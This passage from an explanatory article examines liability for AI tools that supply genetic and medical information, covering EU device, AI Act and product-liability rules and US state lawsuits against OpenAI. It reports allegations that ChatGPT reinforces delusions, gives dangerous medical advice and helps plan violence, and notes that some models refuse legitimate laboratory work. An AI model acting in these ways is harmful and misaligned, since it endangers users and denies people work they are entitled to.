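Under the EU's diagnostics regulation (2017/746), software counts as an in vitro diagnostic device if its manufacturer intends it for examining human samples to provide medical information, including about a predisposition to disease. Devices for human genetic testing are in class C, the second highest of four risk classes, so an independent body normally has to assess them before sale. Older class C devices can stay on the market until the end of 2028 under certain conditions. Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but can't pass them on to another organisation.

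The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds a second set of duties. An AI system is high-risk if it is itself a diagnostic device that needs an independent assessment, as a class C device does. Its provider must design it to keep logs, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Williams waited seven years to see her son's report, so a laboratory that deleted its logs after six months would probably have nothing left to show in a similar dispute.

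The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The consolidated text of the Act shows which date is in force. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting how they trained the models.

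The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. If a company refuses to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of use.

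The directive treats software as a product, but not information. A connector that reads the wrong field could therefore be defective, while a false entry in a database probably could not. It is uncertain how courts will classify a false sentence from a language model, since it is information produced by software. The directive also does not compensate a laboratory that wastes a month on the wrong primers, because it covers harm to individuals, such as injury, and not lost work at businesses.

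### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack.

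The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Such cases mostly concern whether a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. They do not settle whether a particular false answer about a variant injured a patient, or how a doctor, a laboratory and an AI company should share the blame. The reported allegations are about medical advice in general and don't mention genetic results or database lookups.

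The suits could still matter for patients who use chatbots. Athena escaped the unfair trade claim partly because CLIA already regulated it. An AI company that gives medical information directly to the public is not a CLIA laboratory, so it would need a different defence.

### Should users or companies bear more?

One view is that users should bear more of the responsibility when an AI uses tools, because tools make its answers easy to check. A doctor has nothing to compare an answer with if the AI gives it from memory, but can verify one with a ClinVar accession number in about a minute, so not checking is a choice. The doctor also knows the patient's symptoms and what depends on the answer, while a developer can't tell whether it will be used in a lecture or to justify surgery. Professionals who know they are accountable also have a reason to check.

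This works only for faults the user can see. The reviewer in the GENE1 example couldn't see that the copy was old, and a record the connector has cut short can look complete. Patients are in an even weaker position. When a discussion under Resta's article turned to patients taking ownership of their results, Williams replied, "It shouldn't be the job of a parent to check behind professionals".

The opposing view is that developers and the organisations that deploy their tools should bear more responsibility, because using a tool makes an answer look verified. A reply with a working link seems reliable whether or not the linked record supports it. The FDA bases its fourth condition partly on automation bias, which can also lead people not to act because the software didn't prompt them.

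Companies can also fix an error with less work than users need to catch it. Suppose a connector drops the genome build from one answer in 1,000, and users ask a million questions a year. If users spend two minutes checking each answer, they spend about 33,000 hours a year to catch 1,000 errors. The company could probably correct the connector in a few days, and it may be the only one with the logs needed to spot the pattern.

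Companies can fairly reply that if they had to pay for every harmful answer, they might refuse genetic questions altogether, as some models already refuse legitimate laboratory work. Patients would then lose correct answers along with the false ones. Extending liability to the databases would be riskier still, because laboratories that share their classifications in ClinVar might stop if each entry could lead to a lawsuit. Some wrong answers are also nobody's fault. If Athena's classification was reasonable in 2007, a tool that repeated it that year would have been reasonable too.

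The better arguments on each side concern different faults, so responsibility could fall on whoever was able to see the mistake. A doctor or laboratory would be responsible for an error that is obvious from comparing the answer with the record. The company that runs the connector would be responsible for an old copy, a shortened reply or a lookup that never happened. If a company hid the record, it could not reasonably argue that the user should have checked it. When a patient uses a chatbot alone, the company should bear more of the responsibility, because no professional reviews the answer before the patient makes a decision.

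Responsibility for errors of judgement is harder to assign under this approach. If a tool retrieves the right paper but rates its evidence as strong when it is only moderate, a variant specialist could see the mistake in the record, but a family doctor probably could not. Holding the family doctor to the specialist's standard would be unfair, and excusing everyone would leave the patient with no remedy. It is probably fairest to hold the company responsible if it offered the tool to family doctors for that purpose, and the doctor responsible if they used a tool meant for specialists without a specialist's help.
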